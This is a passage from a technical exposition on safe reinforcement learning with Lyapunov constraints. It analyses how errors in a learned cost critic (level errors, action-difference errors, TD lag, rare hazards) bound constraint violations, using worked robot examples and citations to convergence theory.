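A visit at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$ in this average. (Kakade and Langford multiply all their values by $1-\gamma$, which changes both sides equally.)

The proof is a telescoping sum, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) writes out for ordinary values like the ones here. Along a trajectory of $\pi_+$ from the start state, the action at step $t$ has the advantage $Q_D(x_t,a_t)-D_{\pi_B}(x_t)$, which on average equals $d(x_t)+\gamma D_{\pi_B}(x_{t+1})-D_{\pi_B}(x_t)$. When these terms are multiplied by $\gamma^t and summed over the steps, the baseline's values cancel between neighbouring steps, leaving only $-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)$, and the discounted costs add up on average to $D_{\pi_+}(x_0)$. Since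 $D_{\pi_B}(x)$ is the average of $Q_D(x,a)$ over the baseline's actions, the new policy's average advantage in a state is the sum in the brackets.

The algorithm limits the same sum, but with the learned $\hat Q_D$ in place of $Q_D$. In every state it requires $\sum_a(\pi_+-\pi_B)(a|x)\,\hat Q_D(x,a)\le\hat\epsilon$, where $\hat\epsilon=(1-\gamma)(d_0-\hat D(x_0))$. So write $Q_D$ as $\hat Q_D+(Q_D-\hat Q_D)$ in the identity. The $\hat Q_D$ part contributes at most $\hat\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $d_0-\hat D(x_0)$. Moving $d_0$ to the left gives

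$$D_{\pi_+}(x_0)-d_0\ \le\ \underbrace{D_{\pi_B}(x_0)-\hat D(x_0)}_{\text{level error}}\ +\ \underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_+}\Big[\sum_a(\pi_+-\pi_B)(a|x)\,(Q_D-\hat Q_D)(x,a)\Big]}_{\text{action-difference error}}.$$

The left-hand side is the constraint violation. The level error enters only once, at the start state, while the action-difference error enters at every step, hence its factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but only to the extent that the new policy departs from the baseline.

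The inequality is looser than the identity only by the allowance that the new policy leaves unused. If the policy uses all of $\hat\epsilon$ in every state it visits, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so tightening the bound requires more information about the problem.

The derivation assumes that $\pi_+$ satisfies the learned constraint, but distillation and linearisation can both break this assumption. If the policy exceeds $\hat\epsilon$ by 0.01 on average over the states it visits, the bound rises by $0.01/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 for $\gamma=0.99$.

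CPO needs a different bound because it constrains only an average over the baseline's states. The action-difference error is also averaged over those states, where most of the data are, but the bound must also include CPO's penalty for the change in visited states. This penalty is $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\delta$ is the permitted KL divergence and $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the penalty is about $1400\,A_{\max}$.

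### When the episode length is also an estimate

For safe DQN and safe DPI, which have no discount and rely on the stopping-time network $\hat Q_T$, the same argument works if one applies the identity twice, to the constraint cost and to a cost of 1 per step. Write $\Delta(a|x)$ for $(\pi_+-\pi_B)(a|x)$ and $T_B(x_0)$ for the baseline's true expected episode length. Then

$$D_{\pi_+}(x_0)-d_0\le\big[D_{\pi_B}(x_0)-\hat D(x_0)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_+}\Big[\sum_t\sum_a\Delta(a|x_t)(Q_D-\hat Q_D)(x_t,a)\Big]$$
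$$\qquad+\ \hat\epsilon\,\Big\{\big[T_B(x_0)-\hat T(x_0)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_+}\Big[\sum_t\sum_a\Delta(a|x_t)(Q_T-\hat Q_T)(x_t,a)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The sums over $t$ run to the end of the episode. The stopping-time network therefore has its own level error and action-difference error, and multiplying them by $\hat\epsilon$ converts them from steps into constraint cost. Suppose the budget is 2 and the baseline's episodes last 100 steps, but the network estimates 80. The allowance is then 0.025 per step instead of 0.02, and the 20 steps the network left out add $20 \times 0.025 = 0.5$ to the bound.

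Chow and colleagues suggest dividing the estimated budget by the maximum episode length $\overline T$ to save computation. This also avoids both stopping-time errors if one leaves $\hat Q_T$ out of the constraint. The new policy can incur $\hat\epsilon$ at most $\overline T$ times, so the total stays within the estimated budget as long as $\hat\epsilon$ is not negative. The safety argument then relies on one fewer network, but the agent learns more slowly when most episodes end well before the time limit.

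### An example with ten decisions

Suppose a robot makes ten decisions per episode, the episode length is known, and there is no discounting. At each decision, the robot can take a shortcut, which adds 0.5 to the expected constraint cost, or a safe route, which adds nothing. (Attaching the cost to the action does not affect the argument.) The baseline takes the shortcut with probability 0.2, so its constraint value is $10\times0.2\times0.5=1$. The limit $d_0$ is 2, and the task rewards shortcuts, so the robot takes as many as the constraint allows.

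With an exact critic, the budget is 1, or 0.1 per decision. The probability $p$ of the shortcut must satisfy $0.5\,(p-0.2)\le0.1$, so $p$ can be at most 0.4, which gives a true constraint cost of exactly 2. The table compares this case with three inaccurate critics. Its last column gives the true cost after another round in which the new policy is the baseline and the critic makes the same kind of error.

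| Critic | $\hat D(x_0)$ | $\hat\epsilon$ | New $p$ | True cost | After another round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Correct total, but half the difference between actions | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Half of every cost | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Every value 0.5 too low | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The bound given by the inequality equals the actual violation for each critic, because the robot always uses its whole allowance. For the critic that halves every cost, the level error of 0.5 and the action-difference error of $10\times0.6\times0.25=1.5$ add up to a violation of 2. This is more than the sum of the violations from the other two inaccurate critics (1 and 0.5), although it comes from the same two errors, a halved difference and a level error of 0.5. The violation is larger because the inflated allowance permits twice as many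 shortcuts when the estimated cost of each one is halved.

All four critics rank the actions correctly. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) argues that a task-reward critic is harmless as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but that a cost critic that underestimates may produce unsafe policies. The table supports this, since a cost critic must also estimate the size of the differences between actions correctly.

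If the critic outputs a fraction $\kappa$ of every true value, dividing the learned constraint by $\kappa$ gives the exact constraint with limit $d_0/\kappa$. Halving every cost therefore has the same effect as doubling the limit. The critic in the junction example, which underestimates every cost by a fifth, enforces a limit of 2.5 where the user asked for 2. Chow and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with a tighter limit, $d_0(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is now a safety margin. This works against a proportional underestimate if $\delta$ is at least $1-\kappa$, so for the critic that halves every cost, the user would have to halve the limit.

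### Offsets and uniform errors

An offset shared by all of the critic's outputs affects only the level error. If every value is too low by $b$, the violation is at most $b$, regardless of how long the episodes are or how far the policy moves. The offset can also vary between states, as long as it is the same for all actions in a state, and then only its value at $x_0$ matters. The critic's values can therefore be far off in most states without causing any violation, provided that the differences between actions in each state and the total at $x_0$ are correct.

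Usually one would know less than that about the error. Suppose only that no output of the critic is wrong by more than $\eta$. The level error is then at most $\eta$. In each state, the sum over actions is at most $\eta$ times the sum of $|\pi_+-\pi_B|$, which is twice the total variation distance. If TV is the largest such distance in any state,

$$D_{\pi_+}(x_0)-d_0\ \le\ \eta\left(1+\frac{2\,\mathrm{TV}}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

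With $\gamma=0.99$ and TV $=0.1$, the bound is $21\eta$. If constraint costs lie between 0 and 1, constraint values can reach 100, so an error of 1 is one percent of the range. That would be respectable accuracy for a neural network, but the bound still allows a violation of 21, which may be several times the limit.

Kakade and Langford quote a similar result for ordinary reinforcement learning. A policy that is greedy with respect to a value function with errors of up to $\eta$ can be worse than the old policy by at most $2\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$, or $198\eta$ at $\gamma=0.99$. A greedy update may change the action in every state, which corresponds to TV $=1$, where the bound above is $201\eta$. So the Lyapunov constraint gives no special protection against errors in its own critic, and any protection comes from keeping the policy update small.

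The factor of 21 assumes the worst case, in which the critic underestimates the cost of every action that becomes more likely and overestimates the cost of every action that becomes less likely, in all the states the new policy visits. Random errors would mostly cancel, but the update favours actions with low estimated costs, and some of those estimates are low only because of an error.

The bound is also much smaller if the errors are similar for all the actions in a state, because the sum over actions is at most TV times the gap between the largest and smallest error. A critic whose outputs are all too low by between 0.95 and 1.05 can cause a violation of at most $1.05+0.1\times0.1/0.01=2.05$. The bound would be about 22 if we knew only that the errors were at most 1.05 in magnitude.

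The inequality averages the error over the states the new policy visits, so the true constraint cost can still rise substantially when the average error on the training data is low. An error in a corridor that accounts for 0.1 percent of the baseline's visits and 10 percent of the new policy's counts a hundred times as much in the true cost as in data from the baseline. Kakade and Langford describe the same mismatch for task performance and show that the guarantee for the final policy worsens in proportion to the largest ratio between the two visit frequencies.

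### Why overestimating everywhere is not enough

Much recent work treats underestimation as the dangerous error and tries to raise the estimates. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that underestimates attract the agent to costly states by making them look safe, whereas overestimates keep it away from them. They add a cost near states where the agent recently did harm. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the policy allow for uncertainty in the estimated cost, and Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, train a deliberately conservative cost critic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several cost critics and uses an upper confidence bound, a high estimate based on their outputs.

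An overestimate at the start state makes the level error negative, which shrinks the allowance and leaves part of the true budget unused.

The effect of the action-difference error depends on which actions' constraint costs the critic overestimates. An overestimate is protective if the new policy takes that action more often than the baseline does. It is harmful if the new policy takes the action less often, because moving away from it then appears to lower the constraint cost. The baseline favours these actions, so if they are the safe ones, overestimating them makes any departure from safe behaviour appear to add less constraint cost than it does.

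In the ten-decision example, the true cost can exceed the limit even when none of the critic's values is too low. Suppose the critic is exact for the shortcut but sets the safe way 0.1 too high at each decision. The estimated total is then $1+0.8\times0.1=1.08$, and the allowance shrinks slightly, to 0.092. But the apparent difference between the actions shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, so the new probability of taking the shortcut is $0.2+0.092/0.4=0.43$ and the true cost is 2.15, which is over the limit. The higher estimated total lowers the true cost by 0.08 overall, but the smaller apparent difference raises it by 0.023 at each of the ten decisions.

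An upper confidence bound can cause the same problem in a Lyapunov constraint. *Don't Trade Off Safety* compares its raised estimate directly with the cost budget, so a higher estimate is always more cautious. The Lyapunov constraint instead depends on how the estimates differ between actions, so raising them helps only if the increase is larger for actions that the new policy moves towards. That is plausible when the critics disagree most about unfamiliar actions, but the method does not ensure it.

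### Errors over many rounds

With a learned critic, constraint violations do not add up over the rounds of safe policy iteration, as long as some policy satisfies the learned constraints in every round. The inequality's bound for the next policy depends on the current critic's errors and the size of the current step, but not on errors from earlier rounds. Without estimation errors, each policy is feasible because the previous one was, but this bound does not assume that the baseline is feasible. If the baseline is over the limit and the critic's estimate is too, $\hat\epsilon$ is negative and the next policy must have a lower constraint cost than the baseline.

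In the last column of the table, the true cost is 4 with the critic that halves every cost and 2.5 with the critic that has the constant offset. The new policy's estimated cost is exactly 2 under both critics, so the algorithm detects neither a violation nor any unused budget, and the true violation persists without growing.

The critic that halves only the difference between actions still estimates the total correctly, so after the first round it gives the true value of 3. The allowance is now $-0.1$ per decision. Because the estimated cost of each shortcut is only 0.25, the algorithm cuts the probability of taking one by 0.4, twice as much as necessary, and the true cost drops to 1. The budget is then 1 again and the cycle repeats, so every other policy exceeds the limit.

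The partial updates available in safe DPI stop this oscillation. Kakade and Langford proposed this kind of mixture to limit the damage from a greedy step on approximate values. With $\alpha=0.5$, the robot moves only from 0.2 to 0.4, halfway to the 0.6 that the flawed critic allows. Its true cost is then exactly 2, and it stays there. When the critic halves every cost, however, partial updates only delay the violation. The true cost rises to 2.5, then 3.25, and approaches 4. Small steps can therefore compensate for errors in comparing actions, but an error in the total cost has to be corrected in the critic itself.

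All of this assumes that some policy satisfies the learned constraints, which is a strong condition once $\hat\epsilon$ is negative. In a state with only one action, the left-hand side of the per-state constraint is always zero, so no policy can satisfy a negative bound. The constraint can also become infeasible with two actions. If the critic has the correct total but estimates the difference between the actions as 0.2 instead of 0.5, the first round raises $p$ to 0.7 and the true cost to 3.5. The next constraint requires $p$ to fall by 0.75, which is impossible because $p$ is only 0.7. Kushwaha and Biron list an empty or numerically fragile feasible set among the failure modes of Lyapunov-constrained methods in general.

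### A bound from the Bellman residual

So far the bounds compare the critic with the true values. There is another route, which does not require the critic to be close to them. Take any bounded function $\hat L$ of the state with $\hat L(x_0)\le d_0$, and suppose that the new policy satisfies the Lyapunov inequality up to an error $\xi\ge0$:

$$T_{\pi_+,d}[\hat L](x)\ \le\ \hat L(x)+\xi\qquad\text{for every state }x .$$

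Apply the operator again, as in the exact proof. Adding $\xi$ to a function adds $\gamma\xi$ to the result, so after two applications the right-hand side is $\hat L+\xi+\gamma\xi$, and after infinitely many it is $\hat L+\xi/(1-\gamma)$. The left-hand side converges to $D_{\pi_+}$. Hence

$$D_{\pi_+}(x_0)-d_0\ \le\ \frac{\xi}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound is valid even if $\hat L$ does not resemble the constraint value of any policy. For example, setting $\hat L$ to $d_0$ in every state makes it useless as an estimate, but the inequality still holds with $\xi=0$ if no state has a constraint cost above $(1-\gamma)d_0$, and every policy is then feasible. A poor $\hat L$ may, however, rule out nearly all useful behaviour.

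The error does not have to be below $\xi$ everywhere. *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning* (2019) proves Kakade and Langford's identity with an arbitrary function in place of the old policy's value. For constraint costs it becomes

$$D_{\pi_+}(x_0)-\hat L(x_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_+}\big[T_{\pi_+,d}[\hat L](x)-\hat L(x)\big],$$

so it is enough if the average over the new policy's visits is at most $\xi$.

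To apply this to the algorithms, take $\hat L(x)=\hat D(x)+\hat\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\hat D(x)$ is the average of $\hat Q_D(x,a)$ over the baseline's actions. At the start state this equals $d_0$ exactly, by the choice of $\hat\epsilon$. Let $y(x,a)=d(x)+\gamma\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\hat D(x')$ be the temporal-difference target for $\hat Q_D(x,a)$, averaged over next states. Substituting $\hat L$ into the identity and using the learned constraint leaves

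$$D_{\pi_+}(x_0)-d_0\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_+,\,a\sim\pi_+}\big[y(x,a)-\hat Q_D(x,a)\big].$$

The expression in the brackets is the critic's signed Bellman residual. The right-hand side equals the sum of the level error and the action-difference error whenever $\hat D(x_0)$ comes from the same critic. For the critic that halves every cost, each shortcut's target is 0.25 above its estimate, and the robot takes eight shortcuts on average, so the total is again 2.

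Which bound is tighter depends on what is known about the error. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and TV $=0.1$. If no residual exceeds 0.01 in size, the residual bound limits the violation to 1. The values themselves could still be wrong by as much as 1, so the bound for uniform errors would allow a violation of 21. If one knows only that the values are accurate to within $\eta$, the residuals can be as large as $1.99\eta$, and the residual bound gives $199\eta$, compared with $21\eta$ from the bound for uniform errors.

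Temporal-difference training reduces a critic's squared residuals on the available data, but the bound depends on the residuals' signed average under a policy that has not yet acted. In *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Li and Tewari (2023) design their critics around a closely related average. They weight the residuals in a fixed dataset by how much more often the candidate policy would visit each state and action than the policy that collected the data. Their guarantee requires these weights to be bounded, so it does not extend to policies that visit states and actions missing from the data.

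The residual form also shows when overestimation is safe. Suppose a critic is trained as if every use of the safe way cost 0.1, and it fits its targets perfectly. It is then the exact value function of a problem with higher costs, so a policy that stays within the limit in that problem also stays within it in the real one. In the ten decisions, the added costs accumulate through the targets, so the estimated total is 1.8. The allowance falls to 0.02, the new probability is 0.25, and the true cost is 1.25. The same overestimate of 0.1 led to a violation in the previous example because it did not pass back from later decisions to earlier ones. Gao and colleagues add their extra cost to the training targets, so under a Lyapunov constraint it would protect the agent to the extent that the network fits those targets.

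Estimating the baseline's total from sampled trajectories removes the level error, but it can therefore raise the true cost as well as lower it. It helps when the critic underestimates. With the critic that halves every cost, the true cost falls from 4 to 3. With the critic that assigns a cost of 0.1 to the safe way, the sampled total is 1 and the allowance returns to 0.1, but the critic's estimate of the difference between the actions remains 0.4. The robot then takes the shortcut with probability 0.45, and its true cost is 2.25. The critic's inflated total was compensating for its flawed comparison of the actions, and the more accurate total removes that compensation.

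## How accurate is a constraint value learned by temporal differences?

The size of the critic's errors depends on its learning method and training data. The easiest case is on-policy data, in which the baseline chose every action. Even then, the estimated total cost at the start state can be far off while the training loss looks small.

The simplest form of temporal-difference (TD) learning, linear TD(0), describes each state by a list of features $\phi(x)$, such as distances to nearby obstacles, and estimates the constraint value as a weighted sum, $\hat D(x)=w^\top\phi(x)$. After a step from $x$ to $x'$ it changes the weights by

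$$w\ \leftarrow\ w+\alpha\,\big[d(x)+\gamma\hat D(x')-\hat D(x)\big]\,\phi(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The bracket is the TD error, and its average over the possible next states is the Bellman residual.

A constraint value learned by temporal differences can be inaccurate for four reasons. The critic may be unable to represent $D_{\pi_B}$ exactly with any choice of weights. A finite sample may contain too many or too few costly events. The target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state (bootstrapping), so errors in that estimate spread to earlier states. In the deep versions, the target comes from an older copy of the network, which may still reflect an earlier baseline.

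### A lagging target

In the grid-world experiments of Chow and colleagues, the older copy changed about five times per baseline. The junction example, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a limit of 2, illustrates the error this can leave. Suppose the critic has exact values for the first baseline, which never cuts through the hazard. The robot then starts cutting through with probability 0.222, and the true constraint value at the junction rises from 0 to 1.67. After the older copy has changed five times, with a perfect fit each time, the critic's estimate is 0.80. The budget therefore appears to be 1.20 when it is 0.33.

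The estimated difference between the two actions is already correct, at 0.75. Both actions soon lead back to the junction, so most of the critic's remaining error is the same for both. Each refresh multiplies an error common to all states by $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, a refresh removes only one percent of the error, so halving it takes 69 refreshes.

The lag here produces almost entirely level error, which is large enough to make the next policy break the limit. That policy cuts through with probability 0.38 and has a true constraint value of 2.56. The error is on the unsafe side because the agent is gradually using up its budget, so each baseline has a higher constraint value than the one before and the old values are too low. If constraint values were falling, the lag would make the agent too cautious.

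### The classical bound for linear TD(0)

If the baseline stays fixed and the data are unlimited, only the features limit the critic's accuracy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear TD(0) converges in this case and bounded the remaining error. Let $\mu(x)$ be the long-run share of time the baseline spends in state $x$. They measure an error $f$ by its root mean square over visits, $\|f\|_\mu=\sqrt{\sum_x\mu(x)f(x)^2}$.

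Write $D$ for $D_{\pi_B}$ and $\bar D$ for the weighted sum of features closest to it in this sense. TD(0) usually ends up somewhere else. It converges to the function $\hat D$ with the property that applying the Bellman operator to $\hat D$, and then taking the closest weighted sum, returns $\hat D$. Hence

$$\|\hat D-D\|_\mu^2=\|\bar D-D\|_\mu^2+\|\hat D-\bar D\|_\mu^2\ \le\ \|\bar D-D\|_\mu^2+\gamma^2\|\hat D-D\|_\mu^2 .$$

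The equality is Pythagoras' theorem, since the error of the best approximation is perpendicular to every weighted sum of the features. The inequality holds because the Bellman operator shrinks distances by at least the factor $\gamma$ and taking the closest weighted sum never increases them. Rearranging gives

$$\|\hat D-D\|_\mu\ \le\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\,\|\bar D-D\|_\mu .$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is about 7.1. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy state their theorem with the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100, and give the smaller factor in a footnote, crediting it to V. Papavassiliou. Both are worst cases, and *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations* (2020) shows that the factor for a particular problem can be much smaller.

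More data cannot remove this error, because the learned weights converge to those of $\hat D$, which differs from $D$ unless the features can represent $D$ exactly. According to *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026), the weights approach their limit at a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ steps of a single trajectory, if the step size is suitable.

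The proof assumes on-policy data. The operator shrinks distances in the $\mu$-weighted norm because the baseline's long-run visit frequencies stay the same after one more step under the baseline. With data from another policy, the operator may not shrink distances, and TD can diverge.

### From an average to every state

The Lyapunov argument requires its inequality to hold in every state, and the budget depends on the value in one particular state. An error that is small on average over visits can still be large in a rarely visited state. If the root mean square error is $\eta$ and a fraction $\mu(x)$ of visits are to state $x$, the error in $x$ can be as large as $\eta/\sqrt{\mu(x)}$.

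Suppose a robot passes through its start state once every 200 steps, and the features could represent $D$ with a root mean square error of 0.1. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound on the root mean square error of TD(0) is 0.71. If all of that error were at the start state, the estimate there would be off by 10. Such a concentrated error is unlikely, but the theorem doesn't exclude it.

The problem is worse for actions. When the theorem is applied to state-action pairs to cover $\hat Q_D(x,a)$, each pair has weight $\mu(x)\pi_B(a|x)$, so an action that the baseline never takes has weight zero. At the junction, the first baseline always takes the detour, so the bound does not limit the estimated value of cutting through, even though the per-state constraint has to compare these two actions.

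The inequality for the true constraint cost averages the critic's errors over the new policy's visits, so it doesn't quite require the critic to be accurate in every state. If the new policy visits no state or action more than $C$ times as often as the baseline does, the critic's average error over those visits is at most $\sqrt C\,\eta$. This bound is usable for small policy changes, but $C$ is infinite as soon as the agent tries something the baseline never did.

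One can prove a bound for every state directly if the critic has a separate table entry for each state, because the Bellman operator also shrinks the largest error. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy point out that this argument can fail once the critic has fewer parameters than states. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) derives an every-state bound for a linear critic, but only for value functions that are already close to linear in the features.

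### Small residuals, large errors

Nobody can compute $\|\hat D-D\|_\mu$, because $D$ is unknown. The TD error is observable, but it is a poor guide to the level. Suppose that $\gamma=0.99$ and the critic's estimate is 5 too low in every state. Its target is then $0.99\times5=4.95$ too low, so estimate and target differ by only 0.05. Conversely, a residual of 0.05 with the same sign in every state means a value error of $0.05/(1-\gamma)=5$. At the start state, this is the level error, and it may be as large as the whole limit.

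In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove that at $\gamma=0.99$ an average absolute Bellman residual of 1 is compatible with an average absolute value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100. The residual depends on the signs of the value errors as well as their size. If every value is too high by 1, the residual is 0.01, but if each value is too high or too low by 1 at random, the average absolute residual is 1. A squared loss therefore penalises the random errors about 10,000 times as heavily as the common offset. The Lyapunov method needs the opposite weighting, because random errors largely cancel in the constraint cost while a common offset passes directly into the budget.

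The researchers also tested whether the problem occurs in practice. A fully trained agent controlled five simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and generated a million on-policy steps for each. They then used three methods to learn the agent's value function from these data. Bellman residual minimisation changes both the estimate and the target to make them agree. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the target fixed while it fits the estimate, as the constraint critics of Chow and colleagues do. The third method fits observed returns directly. Because the simulator and the agent were both deterministic, the TD error equalled the residual, so the researchers could measure the residual exactly.

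On the humanoid, residual minimisation had a smaller mean squared residual than fitted Q-evaluation (1.11 against 45.58) but a larger average value error (6 percent of the average true value against 2 percent). The same happened on the four-legged ant, where the residuals were 2.54 and 37.95 and the value errors were 16 and 11 percent. On the one-legged hopper, fitted Q-evaluation had both the smaller residual and the smaller value error.

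These errors are modest, and Fujimoto and colleagues find that on-policy residuals do correlate strongly with value errors among value functions trained by the same method. A falling residual is therefore some evidence that a given critic is improving, though it doesn't show how large the remaining error is. The loss of fitted Q-evaluation doesn't show this either. The experiments also use ordinary rewards, which these agents collect at nearly every step, whereas constraint costs are often zero for thousands of steps.

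Gaps in the data cause a separate problem. If the data contain a step into some state but no step out of it, the critic can assign that state any value and still have zero residual on the data, as long as it adjusts the preceding state's value to match. Such gaps are rare in on-policy data but much more common in replayed data from other policies.

Later theory still bounds the value error in terms of the residual. *Schrödinger–Föllmer Actor–Critic* (2026) does so with a lemma that holds for any bounded critic, and *Neural Actor–Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (2026) uses a property it calls Bellman coercivity. These results are compatible with the findings of Fujimoto and colleagues, who also prove an upper bound of this kind. Such bounds help only if the residual is averaged over the right states, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) calls it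 essential that the training data cover the states and actions on which the policy will be evaluated.

### Rare hazards

Even a critic that can represent the values accurately and has no lag can't learn about a harm that is missing from its data. In the ten-decision example, each shortcut adds 0.5 to the expected constraint cost. Suppose this is because one shortcut in a thousand ends in a collision with a constraint cost of 500. The baseline takes two shortcuts per episode, so 250 episodes contain about 500 shortcuts. The probability that none of them ends in a collision is $0.999^{500}$, or 61 percent.

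The table tracks a critic that learns the observed frequency perfectly. As before, the limit is 2 and the robot takes as many shortcuts as the learned constraint allows.

| Collisions in the data | Probability | Estimated cost per shortcut | New probability of a shortcut | True constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 30% | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 8% | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 or more | 1% | 3 or more | at most 0.07 | at most 0.33 |

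The estimate is unbiased, since its average over all possible datasets is exactly 0.5. But it is too low in 61 percent of them, and those datasets lead to a violation. The new policy's true constraint cost, averaged over all datasets, is about 3.4. The overestimates can't offset the underestimates, because too much caution lowers this cost by at most 1, the baseline's cost, whereas failing to detect the danger raises it by 4.

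The next 250 episodes will probably correct the mistake. They contain 2,500 shortcuts, and the chance of another dataset without a collision is 8 percent. However, the agent discovers the mistake by having two or three collisions. Capping the size of each policy update would limit the damage in the meantime.

Collecting more data first would require about 3,000 shortcuts for a 95 percent chance of observing even one collision, and about 100,000 to estimate the collision frequency with a relative standard error of 10 percent. A neural network may do better if its training data includes collisions in similar places, but it may equally generalise from the many harmless shortcuts.

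### Monte Carlo returns and generalised advantage estimation

The Monte Carlo method estimates the baseline's total cost from sampled trajectories. It avoids bootstrapping but omits any costs incurred after the trajectories end. With $\gamma=0.99$ and costs of at most 1 per step, stopping after 200 steps can omit up to 13.4 of the discounted total, compared with up to 0.004 after 1,000 steps.

The drawback of Monte Carlo estimation is its variance. In the same example, the average cost of 250 episodes has a standard deviation of 1.4 around a true value of 1. The average is 0 when the data contain no collision, 2 when they contain one and 4 when they contain two. Monte Carlo estimation therefore misses any hazard that does not appear in the data. It is most useful when harm is frequent and the critic's errors come from its features or its lag.

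Generalised advantage estimation, which the PPO versions of the method use to compare actions, lies between the two:

$$\hat A(x_t,a_t)=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\Big[d(x_{t+l})+\gamma\hat D(x_{t+l+1})-\hat D(x_{t+l})\Big].$$

With $\lambda=0$, the estimate is the TD error of a single step. With $\lambda=1$, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the observed return minus $\hat D(x_t)$. Values in between reduce the variance by relying on the critic for later costs. At $\lambda=0.95$, a collision 50 steps after the action directly contributes only $0.95^{50}$, or 8 percent, of its discounted cost. The estimate depends on $\hat D$ for the other 92 percent. If the critic has not yet learned that the states leading up to the collision are dangerous, the estimate misses most of the cost even though the collision is in the data.

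Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analysed the same weighting as a way to train the critic itself, called TD($\lambda$). At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in their error bound (with the improvement from the footnote) falls from 7.1 for $\lambda=0$ to 1.8 for $\lambda=0.95$ and 1 for $\lambda=1$. But in a shorter conference version, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, they mention many experiments in which a smaller $\lambda$ made learning considerably faster.

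### What is known about neural critics

The classical convergence theorem for TD covers only linear critics. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear critic for which TD diverges even with on-policy data. They called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether TD can also diverge with a neural network.

Many later guarantees avoid the question by covering only very wide networks whose weights are kept close to their random starting values. The output is then nearly linear in the weights (the neural tangent kernel regime), so arguments for linear critics carry over. For such networks, *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Ke, Wen and Zhang, 2024) reduced the number of samples sufficient for accuracy $\varepsilon$ from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ to about $1/\varepsilon$ when the samples are consecutive steps of a trajectory.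 But width alone doesn't guarantee convergence. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) needs an additional condition on how the network relates each state to its successor, and attributes this requirement to TD learning itself.

Naskar and Aggarwal (2026) give the closest result for a constraint critic in *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs*. They train neural critics for both reward and cost, and prove that the expected violation shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ with the number of steps $T$, where the best earlier rate was $T^{-1/4}$. A hundred times more data reduces the bound by a factor of ten instead of about three. The bound also includes a remainder for whatever the networks cannot represent. It assumes finitely many states and actions, a policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin, and smooth activation functions,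 which rules out the common ReLU. More importantly for safety during training, the bound applies to the average over all the policies that the algorithm passes through, whereas the Lyapunov induction needs each of them to be feasible.

A robot with a noisy laser scanner, like the one in the 2020 experiments of Chow and colleagues, doesn't observe its true state. In *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove an error bound for this situation, for a deep ReLU critic trained on the policy's own trajectories. The critic sees only the last $\ell$ actions and observations, and the proof assumes that the influence of older ones decays like $(1-\rho)^\ell$. Ignoring the older ones can change the optimal value by up to $2(1-\rho)^\ell/(1-\gamma)^2$ when rewards are at most 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.2$,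 the critic needs a memory of 45 steps to bring this maximum below 1.

It is unclear how far such results apply to the networks people train. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) describes training truly overparameterised networks as intractable in theory. Without overparameterisation, how fast the error shrinks depends heavily on the number of state variables. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* gives a benchmark rate of $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d_S)}$ for learning a good policy from $n$ independent steps, where $d_S$ is the number of state variables and $\beta$ is the smoothness of the values. At this rate, with ten variables and $\beta=1$, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data.

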